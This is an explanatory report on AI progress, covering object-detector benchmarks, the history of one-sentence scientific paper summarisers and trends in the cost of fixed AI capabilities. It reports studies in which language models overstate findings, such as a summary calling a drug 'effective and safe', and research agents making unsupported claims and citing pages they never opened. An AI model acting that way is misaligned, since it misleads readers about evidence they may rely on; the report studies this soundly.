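| YOLOv8 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| YOLO11 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| RT-DETR | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| LW-DETR | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| D-FINE | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RF-DETR | 54.7 | 61.7 |

The detectors rank in nearly the same order on the other datasets as on COCO, so the progress on COCO is real, but some of the gaps are much smaller. D-FINE leads RT-DETR, the detector it was based on, by six points on COCO but by only one on the other datasets, and it falls slightly behind there at the lenient overlap threshold of 0.50. The RF-DETR team attributes this to the D-FINE developers' extensive tuning on COCO's validation photos.

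Averaged over all five model sizes, YOLO11 improves on YOLOv8 by 1.1 points on COCO but only 0.2 on the 100 other datasets. Larger models also help little on those datasets, where going from YOLOv8 nano to extra large adds only 1.5 points, compared with 15 on COCO.

Some of RF-DETR's gains on COCO also don't carry over to other datasets. Its nano model beats D-FINE's by 5.3 points on COCO, but on the other datasets it is 0.4 points behind, or 0.4 ahead after extra training. The team also chose from thousands of model layouts before reporting its COCO results, which are on the validation photos.

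Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so the shrinking gaps don't measure overfitting exactly. Roboflow also helped create the 100-dataset test, on which its own detector does best. The YOLO models do suspiciously badly on small objects in that test. YOLOv8 medium scores 6.4 and RF-DETR 35.8, compared with 27.5 and 36.1 on COCO's small objects. Some of that difference may come from how the team trained or ran the YOLO models. An independent group would need to repeat the test to find out.

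The YOLO26 paper lists wider testing as future work but reports one relevant result. On DOTA, a set of aerial images, YOLO26 beats YOLO11 by 2.5 to 3.4 points. Some of that gain comes from changes made specifically for the tilted boxes the test requires.

COCO scores can also miss progress because the benchmark uses a fixed list of objects and doesn't measure whether a detector can look for anything a user types in. YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26, can do this. Its nano model has 3.9 million weights and scores 24.7 AP on LVIS, which tests many more kinds of object. GLIP-T, a well-known model from 2022, scores 26.0 with 232 million weights.

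### A burst, then slower progress

The *RF-DETR* team's T4 tests give the clearest picture of the pace, because they use the same machine and method for every model. Each cell gives AP, with latency in brackets:

| Size | YOLOv8 (January 2023) | D-FINE (October 2024) | RF-DETR (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 35.2 (2.1 ms) | 42.7 (2.1 ms) | 48.0 (2.3 ms) |
| Small | 42.4 (2.9 ms) | 50.6 (3.5 ms) | 52.9 (3.5 ms) |
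| Medium | 47.3 (5.4 ms) | 55.0 (5.4 ms) | 54.7 (4.4 ms) |
| Large | 49.5 (8.0 ms) | 57.2 (7.5 ms) | 56.5 (6.8 ms) |
| Extra large | 50.5 (11.3 ms) | 59.3 (11.5 ms) | 58.6 (11.5 ms) |

In the first 21 months, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 8.8 points at every size. YOLO11, released in the same period, gained no more than two points at any size, so the increase came mainly from the switch to transformers and the extra training data that often went with it. RT-DETR had already achieved most of the increase for the largest models, with 56.1 AP at 12 ms.

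After October 2024, the medium and large models became somewhat faster but slightly less accurate, and the extra-large model did not improve. RF-DETR passed 60 AP with a bigger, slower network. The nano model improved most, but the comparison is not like for like. RF-DETR nano has eight times as many weights as D-FINE nano and does four times as many operations, and a GPU can handle that extra work more easily than a cheap CPU can. D-FINE nano also was not trained on Objects365.

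Since 2020, gains per release in the YOLO line have been small but haven't clearly shrunk. Ultralytics reports that, in the four model sizes from small upward, YOLO11 improved on YOLOv8 by 0.5 to 2.1 points and YOLO26 on YOLO11 by 1.6 to 2.8. From 2017 to 2020, each new version added about eleven points.

Less encouragingly, the small YOLO26 model's entire 1.6-point accuracy gain came from changes to training, since the changes to its network cancelled out. Shifting weight between the heads added 0.2 points, the Muon optimizer 0.4, the Objects365 dataset 0.4 and an automated search for better settings 0.6. If that search used COCO's validation photos, as is common, some of the 0.6-point gain may not carry over to other images.

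The best real-time scores have risen more slowly since 2020. They rose from 21.6 AP in 2017 to 43.5 in 2020, about seven points a year, and then to 60.1 in late 2025, about three points a year. Points probably get harder to gain as scores rise, so the percentage drop in the remaining distance to 100 is a fairer measure. That distance fell by 28% in the first period and 29% in the second, but the second period was nearly twice as long. This comparison is rough because the machines and test photos changed over time.

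YOLO27 may bring another burst of improvement, at least for the larger models. Its medium and large versions use a transformer for the final stage. According to preliminary figures reported by Roboflow, the large version scores 60.4 AP with 165 billion operations per image, compared with 438 billion for RF-DETR 2XL. The nano and small versions keep the older design and gain only 1.4 and 1.0 points over YOLO26, while needing about a third more operations.

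## How did one-sentence summaries of papers go from barely usable to routine?

Summarisers improved differently from detectors, which developers released in successive versions and scored on the same photos. A search engine put the specialised summariser of 2020 into public use within months, and general language models, which weren't built for the task, later caught up with its successors. A free model that fits on one graphics card can now write a passable one-sentence summary of a paper. But many models still make findings sound broader than they were, and the standard score barely reflects this.

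### Learning from titles

By the time Cachola and colleagues presented SciTLDR at a conference later in 2020, it had grown from 3,935 summaries to 5,411, for the same 3,229 papers. Authors had written one for each paper when they submitted it to OpenReview, a public peer-review site. Students at the University of Washington wrote the other 2,182 from peer reviews. Reviewers usually begin by describing the paper, so the students could rewrite the first 128 words of a review as a summary of 15 to 25 words without reading the paper itself.

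The average paper has 5,000 words and the average summary 21, a ratio of about 238 to 1. A well-known set of one-sentence news summaries has a ratio of 19 to 1. But the best-performing summarisers read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion, about 1,000 words in total, which lowered the ratio to 47 to 1. Skipping the rest lost little, since the best single sentence from those three parts scored 52.4 on ROUGE-1, compared with 54.5 for the best from the whole paper.

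One-sentence summaries mostly describe what a paper is about. In a sample of 76 papers, 86% of the author-written summaries named the field and 68% named the type of contribution, such as a new method or dataset. Only 29% mentioned a result.

The team's training method, CATTS, starts with BART, a language model already trained to restore damaged text. BART needed examples of the new task, but SciTLDR had only 1,992 papers for training, so few that the model soon began to memorise them. Titles offered a way round this shortage, because every paper has one and it also condenses the paper into a few words.

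Cachola and colleagues therefore added 20,000 papers paired with their titles. They appended a control code to each input text, indicating whether the model should produce a title or a summary. They repeated the SciTLDR examples until they equaled the title examples in number, shuffled the two sets together and trained BART on the mixture. To summarize a new paper, a user appends the summary code to the input.

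CATTS scored 44.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42.9 for BART trained on the summaries alone. When the models were given only the abstract, CATTS's lead shrank to half a point, which could be chance.

The team also asked researchers to judge summaries of their own papers on a scale from 1 (false or misleading) to 3 (mostly correct). The summaries came from versions of CATTS and BART that had first been trained on news and were only 0.9 ROUGE points apart. Twenty-nine researchers replied, covering 64 papers. They rated the two summaries equally correct for 42 papers, preferred CATTS for 12 and BART for 10. Both models averaged 2.5. The titles did seem to make the summaries more informative, since those from CATTS contained more kinds of information than BART's and were about as informative as the authors' own.

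### Correct but useless

An average of 2.5 out of 3 is hard to reconcile with Clark's trials of the demo, in which two of the three summaries were no use to him. This is probably because the researchers were judging correctness and were told to ignore how much a summary left out. A summary that only rearranges the words of a survey's title would be correct, but it adds nothing for someone who has already read the title.

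None of Clark's three outputs had a main verb, which is normal in a title but odd in a summary. The training method may have contributed to this. If the demo ran CATTS, half of its training examples were titles.

The method went into service anyway in November 2020, when Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, began showing automatic summaries in its results. They covered ten million computer science papers, according to *tl;dr*, a news report for *Nature* by Perkel and Van Noorden. The launch material quoted by infoDOCKET (2020), a news site for librarians, credits "the latest GPT-3 style NLP techniques", a reference to OpenAI's large language model of that year. That description was generous, since the summaries came from BART trained with CATTS, according to Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*.

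Roughly half a year after the demo that Clark called "barely useable", a public service was using the same published method. The developers may have improved the model in the meantime, but the summaries also didn't need to be as good for this use. Someone scanning search results only needs enough information to decide whether to open a paper, and loses a few seconds if the summary is poor.

### Models nobody trained for the task

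GPT-3 and its successors can summarise a paper when a user asks. They learned to do this, along with many other tasks, by training on a huge range of text.

Bilal, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of model on social science in *Machine Learning Information Retrieval and Summarisation to Support Systematic Review*. They wanted one sentence on the design of each study for a review of contracts under which a government pays a service provider only for agreed results. CATTS failed their first test, on five papers. So did two other summarisers, mainly because the abstracts they worked from didn't mention the design.

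For the second test, experts picked out the relevant passages from ten papers. Three judges then chose the best summaries without knowing which model had written them. GPT-3 scored 6.8 points with no training on the task. CITES, a newer specialised model trained on sentences in which researchers describe each other's work, scored 5.5, and a version of BART trained on news scored 0.8. Bilal and colleagues then trained CITES on 31 papers with hand-written summaries, and it tied with GPT-3 in a final round.

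Ten papers are too few to rank two good models, but the result does show that using GPT-3 saved work. CITES needed examples written by experts before it could match GPT-3, and the team expected to write a new set for each new question.

The largest version of GPT-3, though, cost $0.12 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), according to the team's price list. At that rate, summarising the abstract, introduction and conclusion of a typical SciTLDR paper would have cost about 16 cents, and the abstract alone about 3 cents. These figures are rough, because the article's text and price list give prices for a smaller version that differ by a factor of two. Sixteen cents is trivial for a single reader, but summarising the ten million papers in Semantic Scholar's launch would have cost about $1.6 million, which would have been a good reason to use a small specialised model.

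Commercial prices have fallen a long way since then, and people can avoid the fee by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, the top of the range that YOLOv4's developers specified for training in 2020. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights on recent AI papers, without showing them any examples. In an automatic check of four of these models, the papers' abstracts fully supported 90% to 95% of the one-sentence summaries and contradicted about one in a thousand.

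*Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) provides the most useful comparison with human writers. In some biology and medicine review articles, the author adds a sentence or so to the bibliography about why a cited paper matters. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these notes and matched them with the cited papers' abstracts. They showed five open-weight models the same five examples, then gave them each remaining abstract and the length of its human summary. The models ran on a local server and produced 178,105 summaries.

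Many of the papers had notes from several researchers, so Lyu and Ke could also measure how closely people agree with each other:

| Writer | Average length (words) | ROUGE-1 against a researcher's summary | US school grade needed to read it | Words not in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 26.3 | 19.2 | 35% |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion weights) | 60 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 33% |
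| Qwen3 | 153 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 38% |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 39% |
| Other researchers | 25 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 46% |

Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, overlapped with a researcher's summary almost as much as a second researcher's summary did. It was the only model that kept close to the requested length. Qwen3's average length is so high because it sometimes failed to stop. The extra words probably lowered the ROUGE scores of the four wordier models.

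Every model wrote sentences that were harder to read than the abstracts, which averaged a grade 16.2 reading level. This is a weakness in a tool meant to save effort. The researchers' summaries were slightly easier to read than the abstracts.

The comparison is imperfect because researchers may have drawn on the full paper, while the models had only the abstract. Lyu and Ke left out commercial models. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the three models that offer it, because it would have taken too long. They scored the summaries automatically, so the study doesn't show how many were correct.

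By 2025, producing summaries in bulk had become ordinary. In 2020, Cachola and colleagues had to pay students for about 2,000 summaries. *CS-PaperSum* (2025) provides AI-generated summaries of 91,919 papers from 31 computer science conferences.

### Narrow findings, broad summaries

A fluent, on-topic summary can still overstate a paper's findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

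One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary omitted the trial's length and the placebo comparison, which a doctor might well want to know.

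Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increases for the two Claude models were not statistically significant. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, but they didn't test this.

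Experts write more cautiously than language models. The team compared summaries of 100 medical articles by the models behind three chatbots with those in a digest that specialists write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse, almost doubling the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, helped more, with odds 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

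In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises caution about its conclusions, noting that its definition of overgeneralisation is very specific. This is a good point. In one published example, the summary says coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat where the abstract said it "did not", a difference that would misinform few readers.

The data also suggest that changes of tense account for much of the overgeneralisation Peters and Chin-Yee counted. For the four older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralised equals, in every condition, the number that moved from past to present tense. Some of those summaries also dropped important limits, as the dulaglutide one did. But the study didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, so its figures better measure how much models change the wording of conclusions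 than how many summaries mislead.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, used a test closer to what readers care about. It studied AI systems that read many sources and write a report with citations. For each main claim in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary evidence. An automated judge then scored how far the claim went beyond the evidence.

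All seven systems overstated at least 22% of their claims to a degree that mattered. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 did best, overstating 23% to 32% depending on the set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Google's Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93%. Some of the problem may come from systems not reading their sources, since one of the GPT systems opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

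Combining many papers is harder than summarising one, so these rates shouldn't be applied to one-sentence summaries. But given these rates, newer models probably still have the problem.

Jang and colleagues found 23% less hedging in AI papers written after ChatGPT's release than in earlier ones, a drop they attribute to authors writing with its help. Even a faithful summary of a newer paper may therefore sound more certain than a summary of a 2020 paper.

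### Why ROUGE misses this

ROUGE compares a summary with another summary, not with the paper. It also gives every word the same weight, although the limits on a finding often take up only a word or two.

Suppose a researcher's summary is "the drug lowered blood sugar in most teenagers tested". A model that writes "the drug lowers blood sugar in teenagers" turns a result about most of the people in one trial into a general rule. Its sentence still scores 75 on ROUGE-1, because six of its seven words appear in the researcher's summary. The accurate paraphrase "most adolescents on the medicine saw their glucose fall" scores 22.

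Real summaries have the same problem. Cachola and colleagues print two summaries that their models wrote for one paper on neural networks. One describes the proposed method and the other reports a finding, yet both score 40.7. In *SciZoom*, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, scored 24.0 on a version of ROUGE that rewards matching words in the same order, while Llama 3, with 8 billion, scored 28.8. Jang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's lower score to its wordier style. That is plausible, but nobody in the study read the one-sentence summaries to compare them.

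Tests for overstatement have been slow to improve. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that there is no dedicated measure, so it relies partly on how certain the wording sounds. Four months later, Singha Roy and colleagues published a more direct method, but it needs a language model as the judge.

### Was the forecast right?

Whether Clark was right to expect decent summarisers in a range of sciences by about mid-2022 depends on how good "decent" has to be.

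If the standard is being good enough for skimming search results, one-sentence summaries met it in computer science by November 2020. In February 2021, a newsletter from AI2, the nonprofit that runs Semantic Scholar, still listed only computer science. By January 2023, Kinney and colleagues had also trained the summariser on biomedical papers, and by that May it covered nearly 60 million papers in computer science, biology and medicine. The expansion could have come before or after the deadline. ChatGPT, which will attempt a summary in any field, came out on 30 November 2022, about six months after the deadline.

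A tougher standard is a summary as good as one by a researcher in the field. Gemma 3 came close in 2025 on word overlap but not on readability, so by this standard the forecast would be about three years early. The toughest standard is a summary whose conclusion a reader can rely on without opening the paper. Most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2025 did not meet it, even allowing for their strict definition.

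The first standard is closest to what Clark wrote, because he contrasted "decent" with outputs he couldn't use at all. By that standard, he was right to within about half a year.

Clark was less right about how it would happen. Summarisers improved mostly because of general progress in language models, whereas he had thought summarising was hard enough that progress on it would "lead to more general progress in AI".

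Someone extrapolating from the specialised work would have missed this. CATTS gained two ROUGE points by adding titles, so they would probably have forecast a few more points from more titles, citation sentences and hand-written examples, one field at a time. The CATTS scores also aren't comparable with those in *SciZoom*, though together they might seem to show a decline. On the version of ROUGE that rewards word order, CATTS reached 37.3 in 2020, well above the 28.8 of the best small model in *SciZoom*. But the papers differ, and CATTS got credit for matching any one of several human summaries. It had also trained on author-written summaries, so it had learned the style it was scored against.

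Clark's looser forecast, based on a sense of where the whole field was going, held up better than a careful projection of those scores would have. Object detection may also improve in ways that past scores don't predict, since RF-DETR's largest single gain came from a general image model that Meta had trained for other purposes. A plateau in the scores of specialised systems is therefore weak evidence that the task has stopped getting easier.

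## How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

A test score can level off while the cost of reaching it keeps falling, so cost is a separate measure of progress. For language models, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The rate varied widely. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of a high score fell 31-fold a year, while the price of a low score fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the price of using the best available model rose several-fold each year.

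### Three kinds of cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model that reaches a given score. The developer pays for it once. Running compute is the number of operations the finished model needs for each image or question, so it has to be paid for with every use. The market price is what a company charges for that use, and it depends on running compute, the cost of chips and electricity, and the company's profit margin.

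Developers can trade training compute against the compute needed to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running compute about tenfold. A model that is cheap to use may therefore have been very expensive to build.

Researchers report these trends as either a halving time or a yearly factor. If a cost halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so a halving time of nine months means a yearly factor of 2^1.33, or about 2.5. A yearly factor of F means a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln F months, so a cost that falls tenfold each year halves every 3.6 months. Some economists use log points, where a rate of g a year means a factor of e^g.

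Rates that sound similar soon lead to very different prices:

| Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Price of a $100 job after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.4 | $51 |
| 16 | 1.7 | $35 |
| 9 | 2.5 | $16 |
| 4 | 8 | $1.56 |
| 3.3 | 12 | $0.65 |

### Image recognition since 2012

Image classification, in which a model names the main object in a photo, has one of the longest records. The usual test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Training AlexNet, a landmark neural network from 2012, on 1.28 million of these photos took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations.

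Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell by a factor of 44 over the seven years to 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Newer designs seem to save little compute on an easy target, because an old design can reach it with more training. The savings look enormous when the target is so hard that an old design may never reach it, however much compute is used.

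Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one model to the published results of more than 120 networks:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

S is a curve that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and compute is measured as a multiple of AlexNet's. D has the same form as C but uses the number of training images. Each extra year adds 0.159 to C, as does multiplying compute by 2.8 (0.154 × ln 2.8 ≈ 0.159). Using a design one year newer therefore helps about as much as using 2.8 times the compute, which is close to the pair's main estimate of a halving every nine months.

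The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or from a factor of 8 a year down to 1.4. It is probably so wide because newer networks also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether a better design or the extra compute raised the score. The yearly trend in D was too small to distinguish from zero, so later designs seem to have needed less compute but not fewer photos.

Language models improved at a similar pace. Tadepalli quotes an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Detectors appear to have improved more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but that figure is for the compute needed to run them rather than train them.

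### The price of a given test score

Most people never train a model, so the price of using one matters more to them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults).

The research group Epoch AI had recorded each model's score and how many tokens it read and wrote during the test. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied those counts by the lowest price then available. They got old prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For GPQA-Diamond, they had 138 price points covering 93 models.

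Later models also tend to score higher, so the team needed to separate the effect of time from the effect of quality. They fitted this equation to each test:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × years

The middle term adjusts for quality. It stretches the score scale near the top, so going from 90% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 90%. The coefficient c is the price trend among models with the same score. For GPQA-Diamond it was about −1.67, so prices fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

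The main results cover only the models on the Pareto frontier of score and price. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Test | All frontier models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
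| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

The software result comes from 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a price rise.

Any company can run open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Tracking those prices therefore helps to separate technical progress from shrinking profits. On the mathematics test, open-weight prices fell 4.7-fold a year while prices overall fell 11.7-fold, which suggests that sellers of closed models were also cutting their margins.

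To remove hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, and divided by 1.43. But the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The choice makes little difference, since dividing by 1.3 or 1.49 gives 3.6 or 3.1. About threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of what better models and software contributed.

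This trend describes only the best-value models, because the Pareto filter removes any model that costs more and scores lower than an earlier one. Including those models would slow the trend. With every open-weight model included, GPQA-Diamond prices fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval again includes a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that sensible buyers choose the cheapest model that is good enough. That justifies the filter for buyers who compare models on price, but those who stay with one supplier may see much smaller savings.

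### New capabilities get cheaper faster

The team also grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score and tracked the cheapest ones in each band. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band, halving every two and a half months, and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest, halving every 16 months. A forecast that used the average rate for either band would be badly wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of high-scoring models made more use of distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger one's outputs, and of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Timing may matter too. The first model to reach a high score is usually large and expensive, so rivals have plenty of room to undercut it, whereas cheap models could already get low scores when the price data began.

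Another team's finding also gives the slow rate some support. With hardware held constant, energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare the 3.1-fold figure with their own estimate of threefold a year, but the yearly rate is much closer to the lowest band.

### Why the best models cost more to use

People who always use the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running each test on whichever model held the record at the time increased by 3 to 18 times a year.

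The price of reaching a given score can fall while the price of setting a new record rises. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing drops tenfold, but the next record takes a hundred times as much computing. Setting the record then costs ten times as much. This is roughly what happened as developers made models larger and trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

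Higher spending accounts for a good part of the progress on some tests. Under the trend for the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, a model that scored 50% would be followed a year later by one that scored 79%, but only 66% if the cost of the test were held constant. The difference was smaller in mathematics and software, perhaps because those skills gained more from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error and doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

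Because few models set records, the team's samples are small, with seven models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other tests. The range of 3 to 18 is therefore only a rough guide to the pace. The data also end in November 2025.

The price of reaching any particular score soon falls. On the mathematics test, $0.10 bought about the same performance as $1 had three months earlier. But anyone who needs the latest model on the day it comes out, including researchers who test new models independently, faces rising costs. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified already costs thousands of dollars.

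### Where the 900-fold figure comes from

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) give a much larger and often-cited estimate in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They found that the price per token of matching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They picked a score that a well-known model had reached, listed each new model that matched it at a lower price, and fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. They repeated this for many scores on six tests.

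Their prices for GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond show how uneven the declines can be:

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give a rate of about 27-fold. The price fell by more than a hundredfold between November 2023 and May 2024, then hardly moved for seven months, so neither rate describes any actual year very well.

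The 900-fold rate appears to come from only four models that matched GPT-4o's score on the same test. Their prices fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a 63-fold drop in seven months. Extrapolating that pace to a full year gives a drop of around a thousandfold, but the data show no actual 900-fold drop within a year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower, and the first two look weaker than the third. The first is that they counted the whole cost of a test, which matters because reasoning models use many more tokens. But Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, and when they checked whole-test costs, the largest discrepancy was 200-fold against 400-fold. The second is that Cottier and colleagues included the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But the fastest declines they found began after January 2024, and leaving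 out the earlier data raised the median from 50 to 200.

The remaining reason is that Gundlach and colleagues had many more models per test. This and a difference in method seem the most persuasive explanations. Gundlach and colleagues averaged over all scores, while Cottier and colleagues measured each score separately, often over a few months. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at high scores, they found a 31-fold fall, not far from Cottier and colleagues' median.

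Cottier and colleagues' data also include a capability whose price fell more slowly as it aged. Matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, cost $20 per million tokens in September 2022 and $0.20 by December 2023, a hundredfold drop in 15 months. Over the next ten months the price fell less than threefold, to $0.07. The price of matching many other scores fell faster during 2024, so this slowdown wasn't universal.

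The savings were large even after the slowdown. Summarising the ten million papers in Semantic Scholar's launch would have cost $1.6 million at the GPT-3 rate that Bilal and colleagues listed, about $270,000 at the September 2022 rate, and less than $1,000 at $0.07 per million tokens.

### Smaller models with the same scores

One reason for these declines is that developers can now fit the same ability into a smaller model. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a team at Tsinghua University, measures this with a ratio called capability density. This is the number of weights a reference model would need to match the tested model's performance, divided by the number the tested model has. A model with 2 billion weights that performs as well as a 4-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2.

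*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a later paper that builds on the idea, reports that the highest density among 29 open-source models doubled about every 3.3 months. That is a factor of 12 a year, four times the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better models and software. The two rates measure different things. Fewer weights make each token cheaper, but a small model may need more tokens to get the right answer, and the price covers all of them. The Tsinghua team also develops small models, so it has some interest in the result.

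Density has not risen for every kind of task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law held for facts, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained one to two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models became better at reasoning over the same period but could not store more facts.

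A summariser is given the paper it summarises, so it can probably benefit as smaller models get better at using language. A tool that answers obscure questions from memory still needs a large model, so its running cost will fall more slowly unless it can look the answers up.

### Estimates from 2026

More recent estimates mostly support a rate well below 50-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in the cost of a given capability at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. It also gives reasons to doubt Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, one being that developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on the tests.

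Its main example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Most of the saving came from shorter reasoning, which the price per token doesn't measure.

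*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks list prices without adjusting for quality. The median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, a drop of at least 60-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year. This probably understates the fall for a fixed capability, because the typical model of 2026 is also much better. But the median counts every listed model equally, so the many small, cheap models that developers have added also pull it down.

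Hardware and software also seem to be improving together. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

For an October 2026 study of whether AI could speed up its own development, Tadepalli combined four estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The 3.2-fold open-weight figure for GPQA-Diamond received half the weight. Three other annual rates shared the rest equally: 2.5 for image recognition, 2.7 for language-model training, and 1.1 for only the improvements that help at any scale. The weighted average is 0.92 log points, or a factor of 2.5 a year (range 1.5 to 7.5).

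That average is useful for checking whether a forecast is plausible, but it mixes training compute with running compute. It also leaves out the savings buyers get from cheaper chips. Including Epoch AI's latest hardware rate would raise the factor from 2.5 to about 3.7.

### Which rate to use

For a mature, narrow task, a reasonable forecast is that the cost of a fixed result will fall by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, with 2 as the central guess. The factor is 1.7 for the lowest GPQA-Diamond band. For detectors, the number of operations falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, and including cheaper hardware brings the yearly fall in cost to a factor of about 2. The two image-recognition rates, 1.7 and 2.5, are for training, but they suggest a similar pace.

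For a capability that only the newest models have, a better starting point is that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 3 to 30. The high end is plausible for the first year but much less so after that, because the first price often includes the avoidable expense of a large model that wasn't designed to be cheap, and later developers can remove that expense only once.

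Suppose an AI system can do a new kind of job for $1,000. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, the job would cost between $10 and $40 after two years. If the price then halved each year, as it does for a mature task, the job would cost between $5 and $20 after three years. Someone who kept using the fast rate would predict $1 to $8.

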